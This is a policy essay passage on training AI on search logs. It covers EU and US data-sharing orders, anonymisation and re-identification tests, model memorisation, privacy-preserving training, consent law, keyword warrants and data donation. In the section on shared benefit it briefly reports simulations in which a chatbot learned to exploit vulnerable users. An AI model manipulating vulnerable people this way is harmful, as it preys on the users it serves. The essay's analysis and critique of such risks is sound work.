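1. **Remove identifying attributes.** Google deletes the identifiers and exact times but keeps the day. It also deletes the web addresses of advertisements and replaces pictures used as queries with a placeholder.
2. **Suppress rare terms and long queries.** Software picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and splits the rest of the query into words. Google must drop the query unless at least 50 signed-in users in Europe have searched for each of these items within 13 months. It also drops queries that exceed a length limit, which it sets for each language so that 95% of the unique queries from 2025 fall below it.
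3. **Put each searcher in a large group.** At least 1,000 signed-in users must have searched that day with the same region, type of device and language. If fewer did, Google replaces the region with the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record. It also replaces exact viewing times with intervals.
4. **Link a few searches.** Google may connect up to three queries from one person, if the person clicked a suggestion that led to the next query or typed a new query that contains the previous one.

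The regions have between about 150,000 and 800,000 inhabitants. The European Commission says that 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000, while PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* gives the minimum as 25,000. The article also reports that, according to Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer who advised the Commission, its team didn't try to provide a formal guarantee such as differential privacy because that would have been largely incompatible with keeping the data reasonably useful.

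The Commission's rule on rare terms removes between 10% and 20% of unique queries, compared with at least 90% under Google's method, because it checks each name and word separately, whereas Google counted whole queries. The query "Losing my dental licence over gambling" would probably pass the Commission's rule, since all six words are common, but Google's method would remove it unless 29 other people had typed it.

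The length limit makes the logs less useful for studying values. Desfontaines puts the limit for English somewhere between 50 and 75 characters. Google would therefore remove "How do I tell my wife that I have lost all of our savings playing online slots", which has 78 characters, while "free spins no deposit", with 21, is well under the limit. People need more words to explain a situation than to ask for a product, so the limit disproportionately removes the queries most like conversation.

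In May 2026 Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar query that at least 30 users had typed. The Commission objected that this could change the meaning. In its example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" becomes "dundrum to red cow", which the software rates as 97% similar despite the missing "bus". Over 13 months, fewer than 10% of unique queries would have kept their original wording.

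### Contracts, audits and limits on use

The Commission accepts that some risk remains after the four steps and relies on contracts to reduce it to an "insignificant" level. Companies that receive the data must keep it in a separate computing environment, where they can't combine it with other data. They may not try to identify anyone or link further searches to the same person, and even a failed attempt breaks the contract. They must record every access and delete the data after 13 months.

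A company must pass an independent audit to receive the data. It must undergo a second audit within six months and another every year after that, and the Commission can order more.

Besides the ban on training general-purpose AI models, the order rules out advertising, consumer profiling and unrelated services. Recipients can still train models that rank pages, correct spelling or fetch web pages for a chatbot to cite. Of the three uses in the first section, only ranking pages is still allowed.

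The anonymisation protects only the person who searches. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google has to conceal who searched for him but can leave his name in the query. Ordinary data protection law still covers the people named in queries, so the anonymised log still contains personal data. In a week of European searches, without applying the rule on rare terms, Google found about 2,400 queries containing both a name and an exact address.

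The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commented on the April draft of the decision. It told the Commission that changes to the data itself should play a "prominent role", with contracts dealing only with the remaining risk (Talus, 2026). It also warned that the measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances, and that its comments were not a general endorsement. The final decision is stricter. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000, limited linked searches to three and added the separate computing environment.

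### The gambling session after the four steps

The three searches from the gambling session would all stay in the records because they are short and use common words. In a typical region, more than 1,000 people will have searched in the same language on the same kind of device that day. If not, the records would give only the country instead of the region.

Google replaces the time spent on each result with an interval. It divides the times within each group into five equal parts, so the 12-second visit would probably fall into one of the lower parts and the 25-minute visit into the highest. The four-minute visit to the debt page might well fall into the highest part too, and then the log would no longer show that the person spent six times as long on the free spins.

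The link between the searches disappears. "Gambling debt help" doesn't contain "how to stop gambling", and "free spins no deposit" contains neither. Google would connect the first two searches if the person reached the debt query by clicking a suggestion, but a search engine is unlikely to suggest free spins to someone who has just asked for help with gambling debts. Without such a click, a rival would receive three separate records in random order, among those of at least 1,000 other people. Either way, it couldn't tell that the person who wanted to stop gambling had searched for free spins 40 minutes later.

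This follows from how the Commission chose which searches to connect. Someone who types "grand prix" and then "grand prix attack" is rewording one request, and a search engine can use the second query to learn that the first was about chess. The rule keeps such searches connected because they improve search and reveal little about the person. It separates searches that use different words, which is usually where a conflict between what someone wants to want and what they do appears.

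| Method | The three queries | Time on each result | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 2006 | Kept | Not recorded | Kept |
| Google's own dataset | Kept as totals | Lost | Lost |
| The Commission's order | Kept | Kept as intervals | Lost |
| Korolova and colleagues | Kept as noisy totals, if common enough | Lost | Lost |

A search company could still study the link between people's searches and what they do later, before it anonymises the logs. Suppose that 100,000 people searched for help with gambling last year, and 8,000 of them opened a casino page later the same night. If each person counts at most once, the company can publish the count of 8,000 with differential privacy at ε = 1, and the noise will change it by more than 3 only about 5% of the time. A developer could use the result to make an assistant more careful about casino offers after such a search.

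However, someone has to think of the question first, because a company can't publish every pair of queries and let a model find the interesting ones. A million distinct queries form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of which occur in one person's history or in nobody's. The figure of 8,000 also doesn't show why each person opened the casino page, and it would include the worried sister.

### Attempts to break the protection

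Google says its engineers identified several people in under two hours from data treated under the April draft. The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts, tested for at least two months in all, and looked for the worst cases in an environment without the required safeguards.

The Commission instead asked whether an attacker could, with high certainty,

- choose a person and have a significant chance of finding some of their searches
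- choose a search at random and have a significant chance of identifying who made it
- identify a large number of people by fairly simple methods.

The Commission considered that none of Google's examples met these criteria. Sánchez and his co-authors object that the Commission never says how large a "significant" chance is.

The Commission's experts tried to rebuild search histories. In groups of 1,000 queries, they correctly linked queries on a similar topic in as few as 10% of cases, and they did little better than chance with unrelated queries. The gambling session would be hard to rebuild this way, because its last query shares no words with the first two. The experts did much better with nearly identical queries. Google found a mistake in their report, which gave a success rate of 20% in groups of 5,000 when the true figure was about 50%. The Commission calls this a clerical error that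 doesn't affect the conclusions.

Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon had already pointed out the draft's main weakness in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, and the final version retains it. Google checks whether each word is common and whether many people share the searcher's region, device and language, but it never checks how many people in that region typed the whole query, and there may be only one.

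Two studies from November 2026 tested the final measures on real searches that Google supplied. They reached different conclusions. Each shares an author with the earlier critique, so neither is wholly independent of it.

d'Entremont and colleagues tried to measure how often an attack succeeds. They chose 98,501 real people who had taken part in public events such as conferences and races, compiled profiles of them from public sources, and looked for their searches in the data. Google checked the suspected matches. The researchers correctly identified 0.094% of their targets, or about 93 people, at an average cost of three hours and €105 for each. They had decided beforehand to regard anything under 0.47% as insignificant, a limit that takes the contracts into account and assumes that five separate teams might attack the data.

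The result from d'Entremont and colleagues is reassuring on average, but it depends on several assumptions. One region exceeded the limit, and so did the overall rate in some calculations, for example when every uncertain match was counted as correct. They also assumed that Google's software recognises at least 88% of names and other direct identifiers. Their targets were people with an event in their public biography, so the rate may differ for other people. The average also matters little to someone with a stalker, because three hours of work wouldn't deter a stalker who had access to the data.

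Sánchez and colleagues focus on Ireland and Spain and report many examples in which simple methods identified people, connected their records or revealed confidential facts about them. They conclude that the measures meet none of the Board's three criteria for anonymous data: that nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to another or infer something specific from it. They add that, because Google dominates search in Europe, an attacker can be nearly sure that a target is in the data, so a unique match is probably the right person.

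The two studies are compatible, because examples show that an attack can work but not how often it does. The steps probably protect most people from most attacks, but they don't guarantee that any given person is safe, so the contracts are essential. A developer who published the same data openly couldn't rely on these results.

The protection also depends on whether Google's filtering software works. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports the search engine DuckDuckGo's complaint that outside auditors will examine the recipients but not Google's filters. DuckDuckGo expects to receive the data and worries mainly that Google will remove too much, but an outside audit of the filters could also show whether they miss names.

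Google appealed to the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026, according to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026). It has also asked for interim relief, a temporary court order while the case continues, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Sharing is due to begin in January 2027. The Commission will review the measures within two years and can change them earlier if independent tests reveal a problem. A national data protection authority might decide that searchers remain identifiable. The European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* finds no clear rule on whose assessment would then prevail.

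### Models that repeat their training data

Even if nobody breaks into the log, a model trained on it may reveal what it contains. Language models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them word for word. In 2021 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated a large amount of text with it, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were in the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details, and some appeared in only one training document.

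Search logs could make this worse because people often repeat searches, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Someone who types their name and illness every week gives the model the same words about fifty times a year. The Commission's rule on rare terms helps because it counts people, not searches, so it removes a surname that only one family looks up, but the query about the dental licence would still reach the model.

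The Commission requires recipients to check, before releasing a model, that it doesn't reproduce data in a way that could identify searchers. This test is worth doing, but passing it shows only that the testers' prompts didn't extract such data. A reward model is less likely to reveal data than a chatbot because it produces a score instead of text. But an unusually high score for one exact pair of query and page might suggest that the pair was in the training data.

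### Private training and its cost

Developers can apply differential privacy to the training itself. At each step, the training program calculates how each example would change the model, scales down any change above a fixed limit, and adds noise to the total. This limits the effect of any single example, so the model learns mainly what many examples have in common.

Training with differential privacy lowers a model's quality. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained this way from the start, with ε at no more than 2. Google's researchers judged it roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. When they gave it the beginnings of passages from its training data, they detected no tendency to continue them from memory.

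VaultGemma's guarantee applies separately to each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). A frequent searcher's history could fill hundreds of these, which would make the guarantee much weaker for the person as a whole. A developer who trains on search logs should therefore limit each user's effect on the model, which requires more noise for the same ε. The size of the logs partly makes up for this, because the same amount of noise matters less when a model learns from more people. But the model will still learn least about people with unusual aims, whom search engines already serve badly.

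Another option is to replace real queries with synthetic ones. In 2023, Carranza, Farahani and colleagues proposed training a language model with differential privacy to write plausible queries for web pages, then training the search system on those queries. In their experiments, this produced better search results than training the search system directly with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee covers single queries, not a person's search history.

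A generator of this kind learns which words suit a page, which helps with ranking. To preserve anything like the gambling session, it would have to learn from whole evenings of searches, and even then it could reproduce only patterns that many people share. Synthetic data also need checking against real data. The Commission requires Google to provide up to 10 million artificial queries, but only so that companies can try out the format before they buy.

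The third possibility is to leave the history on the person's phone. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes, which a server then averages. Google has used the method for years to predict the next word on its keyboard. In a 2018 experiment by Hard, Rao and colleagues, a model trained this way predicted words better than one trained on a server, because the phones held more realistic examples of what people type. The changes can still reveal something about the data, so Google later added differential privacy to its keyboard models. Predicting a word is a much smaller task than working out what someone values, and a phone can train only a fairly small model.

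Of these arrangements, only this one would let a personal assistant notice the change between 23:12 and 23:50 and ask about it without telling anyone else, because the assistant would run on the phone, which still has all three searches in order. But the developer couldn't see what goes wrong unless users volunteered to share their conversations. Meta's researchers found out about their chatbot's endless goodbyes by reading conversations, which they couldn't have done if those conversations had stayed on users' phones.

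## Consent, purpose and legal limits

The last premise is that using the logs this way is legitimate. People can object to what a developer does with their searches even if nobody identifies them. Whether they have a right to object depends on what they agreed to when they searched and whether the developer needs their agreement.

### What a searcher has agreed to

The idea of informed consent comes from medicine and research on human subjects. People give it when they know and understand what will happen, are free to refuse, and agree. People using search engines rarely meet all of these conditions.

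Google states in its privacy policy that it uses information from its existing services to develop new ones. This could cover training an AI system, but someone who accepted the policy in 2010 could hardly have foreseen that use. Most people don't read such documents. In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

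Better privacy notices would help only a little. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum points out that a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, while a complete one is too long to read. She calls this the transparency paradox.

People can use another search engine, although Google's dominance suggests that few consider this a real choice. They can also delete their search history, but this doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

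Consenting to the recording of a query also doesn't mean consenting to every conclusion someone might draw from it. When the person in the gambling session searched for a page about how to stop, they didn't ask anyone to combine that query with their visit to a casino page 40 minutes later and infer a weakness for gambling.

### Contextual integrity and the benefits of shared logs

If valid consent is so rare, it may be the wrong test. As an alternative, Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy means information moves in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist but not with their employer, whether or not they signed a form. She judges a flow of information by whom it is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it moves.

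| | Ranking pages | Teaching an AI what people value |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The searcher | The searcher, and others who resemble them |
| Sender | The searcher | The search company |
| Recipient | The search engine | An AI developer, or another part of the company |
| Information | Queries and clicks | Conclusions about goals, habits and weaknesses |
| Terms | In return for better results | None that the searcher knows of |

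By this test, using logs for ranking fits the setting, but using them to learn values departs from it. Nissenbaum treats a departure as suspect unless good arguments show that the new practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. One purpose of a search engine is to let people look into things they aren't ready to discuss with anyone, such as an illness or doubts about their religion. A use that made people afraid to search would work against that purpose, however useful the resulting AI system was.

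Defenders of using the logs can reply that search engines have always learned from their users. Everyone who gets a corrected spelling or a well-ranked page benefits from what earlier users typed and clicked. Someone who wants these benefits but refuses to contribute is taking advantage of everyone else. Each person gives up almost nothing by contributing, and if the engine had to ask permission for every use, results would get worse, especially for rare queries with few clicks to learn from.

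This is a good argument for ranking but a weaker one for teaching values, because the people who contribute may never use the AI system that learns from them, and because the possible harm is greater. A bad ranking wastes a few seconds, whereas a chatbot can learn to exploit vulnerable users, as happened in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

The two uses can overlap. A company that uses clicks to choose between two versions of the AI summary above its results is still improving its search engine, even though it is also training a language model. If it then uses the reward model trained on those clicks in an assistant that manages people's money, the argument from shared benefit no longer applies. The company would need a new justification, and if the assistant has user accounts, it could ask those users for consent.

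### People who appear in other people's searches

Neither consent nor shared benefit covers people who appear in the log but didn't use the search engine. In one reading of the gambling session, the searcher is worried about her brother. If she had added his name to the query, the log would contain a claim about his gambling that he never made and might deny. He couldn't delete the query, because it would belong to her account, and he probably wouldn't know it existed.

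A developer could remove names before training, which would protect the brother from exposure but wouldn't protect people from what a model learns about their group. Suppose that 90 of 100 people with the same illness allow a company to train on their searches and 10 refuse. The company can learn from the 90 what people with the illness tend to worry about and buy, then apply it to the 10 as soon as it discovers they are ill too. Even a well-run system for obtaining individual consent can't prevent this.

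### Reuse under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, whether or not they are customers. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected them. If a company collected information to provide a service or manage an account and now wants to train AI on it, the company must assess the new use against the original purpose, according to IlSoftware.it's *GDPR, l'UE apre all'AI senza consenso* (2026).

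The GDPR lists factors for assessing whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose, including the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive they are, the consequences for the person and the safeguards. Using search logs to improve ranking passes easily, but teaching an AI system what people value has a weaker link to the original purpose and uses more sensitive material, though strong anonymisation would count in its favour.

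The developer also needs one of six legal grounds for using the data. Consent is one, but AI companies often rely on another, legitimate interest, which doesn't require them to ask anyone. It has a three-step test:

1. The organisation, or a third party, has a legitimate interest.
2. Using the data is necessary for that interest.
3. The rights and interests of the people concerned don't override it.

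The first step is to establish that the interest is legitimate. In *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, CNIL, the French data protection authority, explains that an organisation can presume this if the interest is clearly lawful, precisely defined and real rather than speculative. "Understanding human values" would probably be too vague, while "reducing the number of casino offers shown to people who are trying to quit" is more precise.

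The second step is harder for a developer who wants search logs, because the developer doesn't need everyone's searches if volunteers' searches would serve the purpose almost as well. The third step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, and few people expect their searches to shape the goals of an AI system.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and using AI models, if a company makes the case for each use. But search logs also contain sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, politics and sex life. The GDPR forbids the use of sensitive data unless a special exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's highest court held that even a record of visits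 to certain websites can count as sensitive data. It added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set.

The Digital Markets Act, the law behind the European order for Google to share its search data, also requires Google to get users' consent before using personal data from its search engine in another service it provides separately. Google can't rely on legitimate interest instead. A separate assistant would probably count as another service, though an AI summary on the results page might count as part of search.

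### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new article would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. Companies would still have to show that the use was necessary, balance it against people's rights, and give everyone an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

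European regulators saw no need for the article because companies can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a summary of a joint opinion from February 2026. Inside Privacy's *EU Regulators Issue Opinion on Revisions of GDPR and Other Data Laws* adds that the regulators wanted the article, if lawmakers kept it, to refer explicitly to the three-step test and define "operation" of an AI system. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, also criticises the lack of a definition and notes that national governments could reintroduce a consent requirement.

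The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, moved the article into the non-binding preamble in May and restored it in September. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) analyses the version of 2 October. That version keeps the three-step test, but lawmakers would already have settled part of the first step for every kind of AI. The blog post warns that this could influence the later steps too. It also points out that "operation" would cover what people type into an AI system, including about others, such as the worried sister's brother.

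The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". Noyb says the position would automatically make any use of data for AI lawful, even for people who were never customers and for decades-old data. It adds that the Council's text refers only to the existing right to object, which applies in specific cases.

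The word "automatically" seems too strong. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes legitimate interest under the existing rules as the continuing legal basis. But noyb is right that the change would cover old data and people who never signed up, which matters for search logs because they go back decades.

The proposed exception for sensitive data would help search companies less. The regulators supported an exception for "incidental and residual" sensitive data, meaning traces that remain after a company has tried to remove such data. But questions about illness and religion are a large part of why a search log is interesting. A developer who wants the log because people are candid in it would have difficulty arguing that this sensitive data is incidental.

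The Council would keep the current definition of personal data but clarify how it applies. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the same data could then be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Google's log would remain personal data for Google, but the GDPR might not apply to a developer who received a well-protected copy.

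None of this is law yet. Rudl reports that the European Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions will negotiate.

### The American order to share search data

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrote its terms to allow AI training. The largest planned transfer of American search data would be made under competition law, which doesn't require searchers' consent.

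In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search. After a second trial, he ordered it to share data with "qualified competitors", companies that meet certain conditions. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* describes the shared data as a one-time snapshot to help rivals build search engines or AI products. "One-time" may not apply to all the data, because a court filing published by the US Department of Justice (2026) lists the frequency of "user-side data" disclosures as a separate term of the judgment.

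This order covers AI products, whereas the European one bars recipients from training general-purpose models. In asking for a pause, Google objected that the data could go to AI companies such as OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*. Google also argued that the order would endanger the privacy of hundreds of millions of Americans and that people outside the case have an interest in what happens to their queries. Google has a commercial reason to say so, but the point about people outside the case is correct, because they gave their searches to Google and neither side asked them whether a rival could have them.

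Mehta refused the pause on 7 May 2026 because sharing was still months away and any harm from it was still uncertain. MLex (2026) reports that he left Google free to ask again, and that the government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access. The government expected sharing to become possible in the autumn or winter.

The enforcers have appealed for tougher remedies, and Google has appealed to overturn the monopoly ruling. *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington will hear oral arguments in January 2027. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the committee overseeing the order has said AI companies can receive Google's search results. These are lists of results supplied on request, and the committee's advice doesn't concern the logs of what people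 searched for.

### How companies obtain permission

AI companies already train on what their users type, and they mostly get permission through settings. The table shows the terms for consumers at the end of 2025, from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Hub*, OpenAI's and Microsoft's help pages, and DuckDuckGo's privacy policy. Business customers generally get stricter terms.

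| Service | Does the company train on it? | How long does it keep the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | If the user allows it, with the switch preset to "on" | Up to 5 years with permission, usually 30 days after deletion without it |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then usually up to 30 days |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes for adults, unless they turn off the activity setting | 18 months by default, but up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
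| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default |
| DuckDuckGo search | No | It keeps no search histories tied to a person |

Microsoft's terms are the most relevant here because they list anonymised Bing searches, as well as Copilot conversations, as AI training data. Under OpenAI's terms, if a user who has opted out of training gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Users could easily miss this exception.

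Most of these companies treat silence as agreement, and the default greatly affects how many people agree. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people who had completed an online health survey whether researchers could contact them about other surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to do so, while 96% counted as having agreed when they had to tick a box to refuse. About half of the apparent consent in the second group came from the default. A company with an opt-out can't tell which users would have agreed if asked.

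A company can also be forced to break its promises about how long it keeps data. For several months in 2025, a US court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case.

### Police requests for searches

The police can also ask for stored searches. Ordinarily, they have a suspect and obtain a warrant for that person's records. With a keyword warrant, they start with a search term and ask the company to identify who typed it (Scolforo, 2026, *Your Google search history can be used against you in court*). Google then has to look through everyone's searches to find the few that match.

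The leading state rulings disagree about whether people have a right to privacy in their search history. In Colorado, police investigating a fatal house fire used a warrant to ask Google who had looked up the address in about the previous two weeks. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that people have a constitutional privacy interest in their search history, even when it is linked only to an internet address and not to a name, according to Justia's *Colorado v. Seymour*. But the court let prosecutors use the evidence. The ABA Journal explains that the court assumed the warrant was defective but excused it because the police had acted in good faith, at a time when no court had recognised such a right. The court made "no broad proclamation" on whether keyword warrants are acceptable.

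In the Pennsylvania case, a man abducted a woman from her home and raped her in 2016. Google's records showed that someone had searched for her address twice a few hours before the attack, which led the police to John Kurtz. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025) reports that three of the state supreme court's seven justices found no constitutional protection for search terms. A fourth said she would agree if she had to decide the question, so there was no majority. According to TechSpot, one opinion compared Google to banks and phone companies. American courts have long held that customers give up some privacy when they give such businesses information.

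The US Supreme Court has since moved in the other direction on a related question, ruling six to three in June 2026 that police carry out a search under the Constitution when they obtain phone location data from Google, and so generally need a warrant (The Washington Post, *Justices say police need a warrant to obtain Google location data*, 2026). The case didn't involve search terms. In October, Google used a similar constitutional argument against a keyword warrant from the Las Vegas police in a murder case (Aldrete, *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"*, 2026).

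Keyword warrants helped to solve both crimes. They also expose people who had innocent reasons for the same search, such as a delivery driver who looked up the victim's address. A company that keeps searches for years to train AI gives the police more searches to request, whatever it promised its users about training.

### Searches after the 2013 disclosures

Some people stop searching when they believe the government can see their searches. In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, showing that the agency was collecting data from Google and other companies. Marthews and Tucker studied the effect in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first published in 2014.

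Marthews and Tucker used Google Trends to compare how searches for sensitive and ordinary terms changed after Edward Snowden's surveillance disclosures. They followed 282 terms in the United States and ten other countries through 2013. Some came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, some were embarrassing, and some were simply popular. Separate raters judged how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government, and how personal it was.

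In the United States, searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2 points on the 0-to-100 Google Trends index. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms, including some about health, also fell.

The comparison with ordinary terms rules out a general decline in searching, but other events could have affected the sensitive terms alone. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably led many people to search for explosives, and the later return to normal would look like fear of surveillance. The fall in searches on personal subjects is harder to explain that way. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, also found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the disclosures.

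An effect of this size would barely change the log as a whole, but it is concentrated in the sensitive searches that make logs more attractive than surveys. It also varies with how much people have to fear, which can reverse an observer's conclusions. Suppose 1,000 people in one state and 1,200 in another want to find an abortion clinic. Abortion is legal in the first state, where 900 of them search for one, and a crime in the second, where only 600 dare to. The log would contain a third fewer searches from the second state, even though more people there want a clinic.

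If a company tells people clearly that it will use their searches to teach an AI system what they value, some will search less freely or try to look respectable. If it doesn't tell them, their searches will be more candid, but they won't have consented to this use. A credible promise to keep searches from the police and delete them early would ease this conflict between consent and candour, because people have less reason to censor their searches when the records can't be used against them.

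### Panels, donations and collective decisions

Developers can also collect logs from people who have clearly agreed to share them. These logs would be much smaller, but developers can ask participants about their searches, which would help to distinguish someone who is keen to gamble from someone who is trying to quit and has lapsed.

**Paid panels.** A company can pay people to install software that records their searches. Unlike a downloaded search history, the software can also record the results they didn't click, which a developer needs to treat a click as a preference for one result over others. But payment attracts people who need the money, and they may still not understand what they are agreeing to. From 2016, Facebook paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app that gave it extensive access to their phones, potentially including their searches and private messages.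 Apple blocked the app in 2019, after the news site TechCrunch reported on it.

Panels also tend to miss the people whose searches are most informative. Suppose 2% of searchers have a gambling problem, and 10% of them agree to join a panel, compared with 40% of everyone else. Problem gamblers would make up only about 0.5% of the panel (0.002 / 0.394). The company can adjust for age or region because it knows how these are distributed in the population, but to adjust for a problem that people hide, it needs an outside estimate of how common the problem is.

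**Data donation.** People can download their search history from Google and give it to researchers. In *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*, Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) requested this data from women whose doctors had referred them to a London hospital with suspected cancer. Of 652 eligible women, 392 joined the study, but 108 of them never completed enrolment, 12 withdrew, and 37 had no usable search history. That left 235, or 36% of those eligible. These women had a strong personal reason to care about the research, so a developer who asked the general public would probably get usable data from a smaller share.

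Donors can also delete embarrassing searches before they hand over the file. This gives them more control over what they consent to share, but it makes the data less complete, because many people would delete a search like the one at 23:50.

Anonymity can produce the opposite bias. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT, with no account required, to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. They collected a million conversations. The researchers warn that most users probably came from the technology world, and that the anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid elsewhere.

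**Collective bodies.** A third way is for people to pool their data and let an elected board or a trustee decide who may use the data and for what. EU law provides for organisations that manage donated data for the public good. In their joint opinion, the European regulators asked lawmakers to keep specific safeguards for these organisations. A collective body has more bargaining power than one person. It could refuse to let a casino buy the logs, demand that the developer publish its tests, and represent people who appear in other people's searches.

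The body's decisions would still reflect whoever takes part. Choosing members by lot only partly corrects this, because most people decline. When the British parliament's climate assembly invited 30,000 households in 2019, about 6% replied. The organisers could balance the final group by age, education and views on climate change, but not by willingness to spend several weekends discussing policy. A majority can also approve a use that mainly harms a minority, as in the example of the diet pages. For searches about addiction, illness or debt, the body should therefore give the people most at risk a veto, or at least require their separate agreement.
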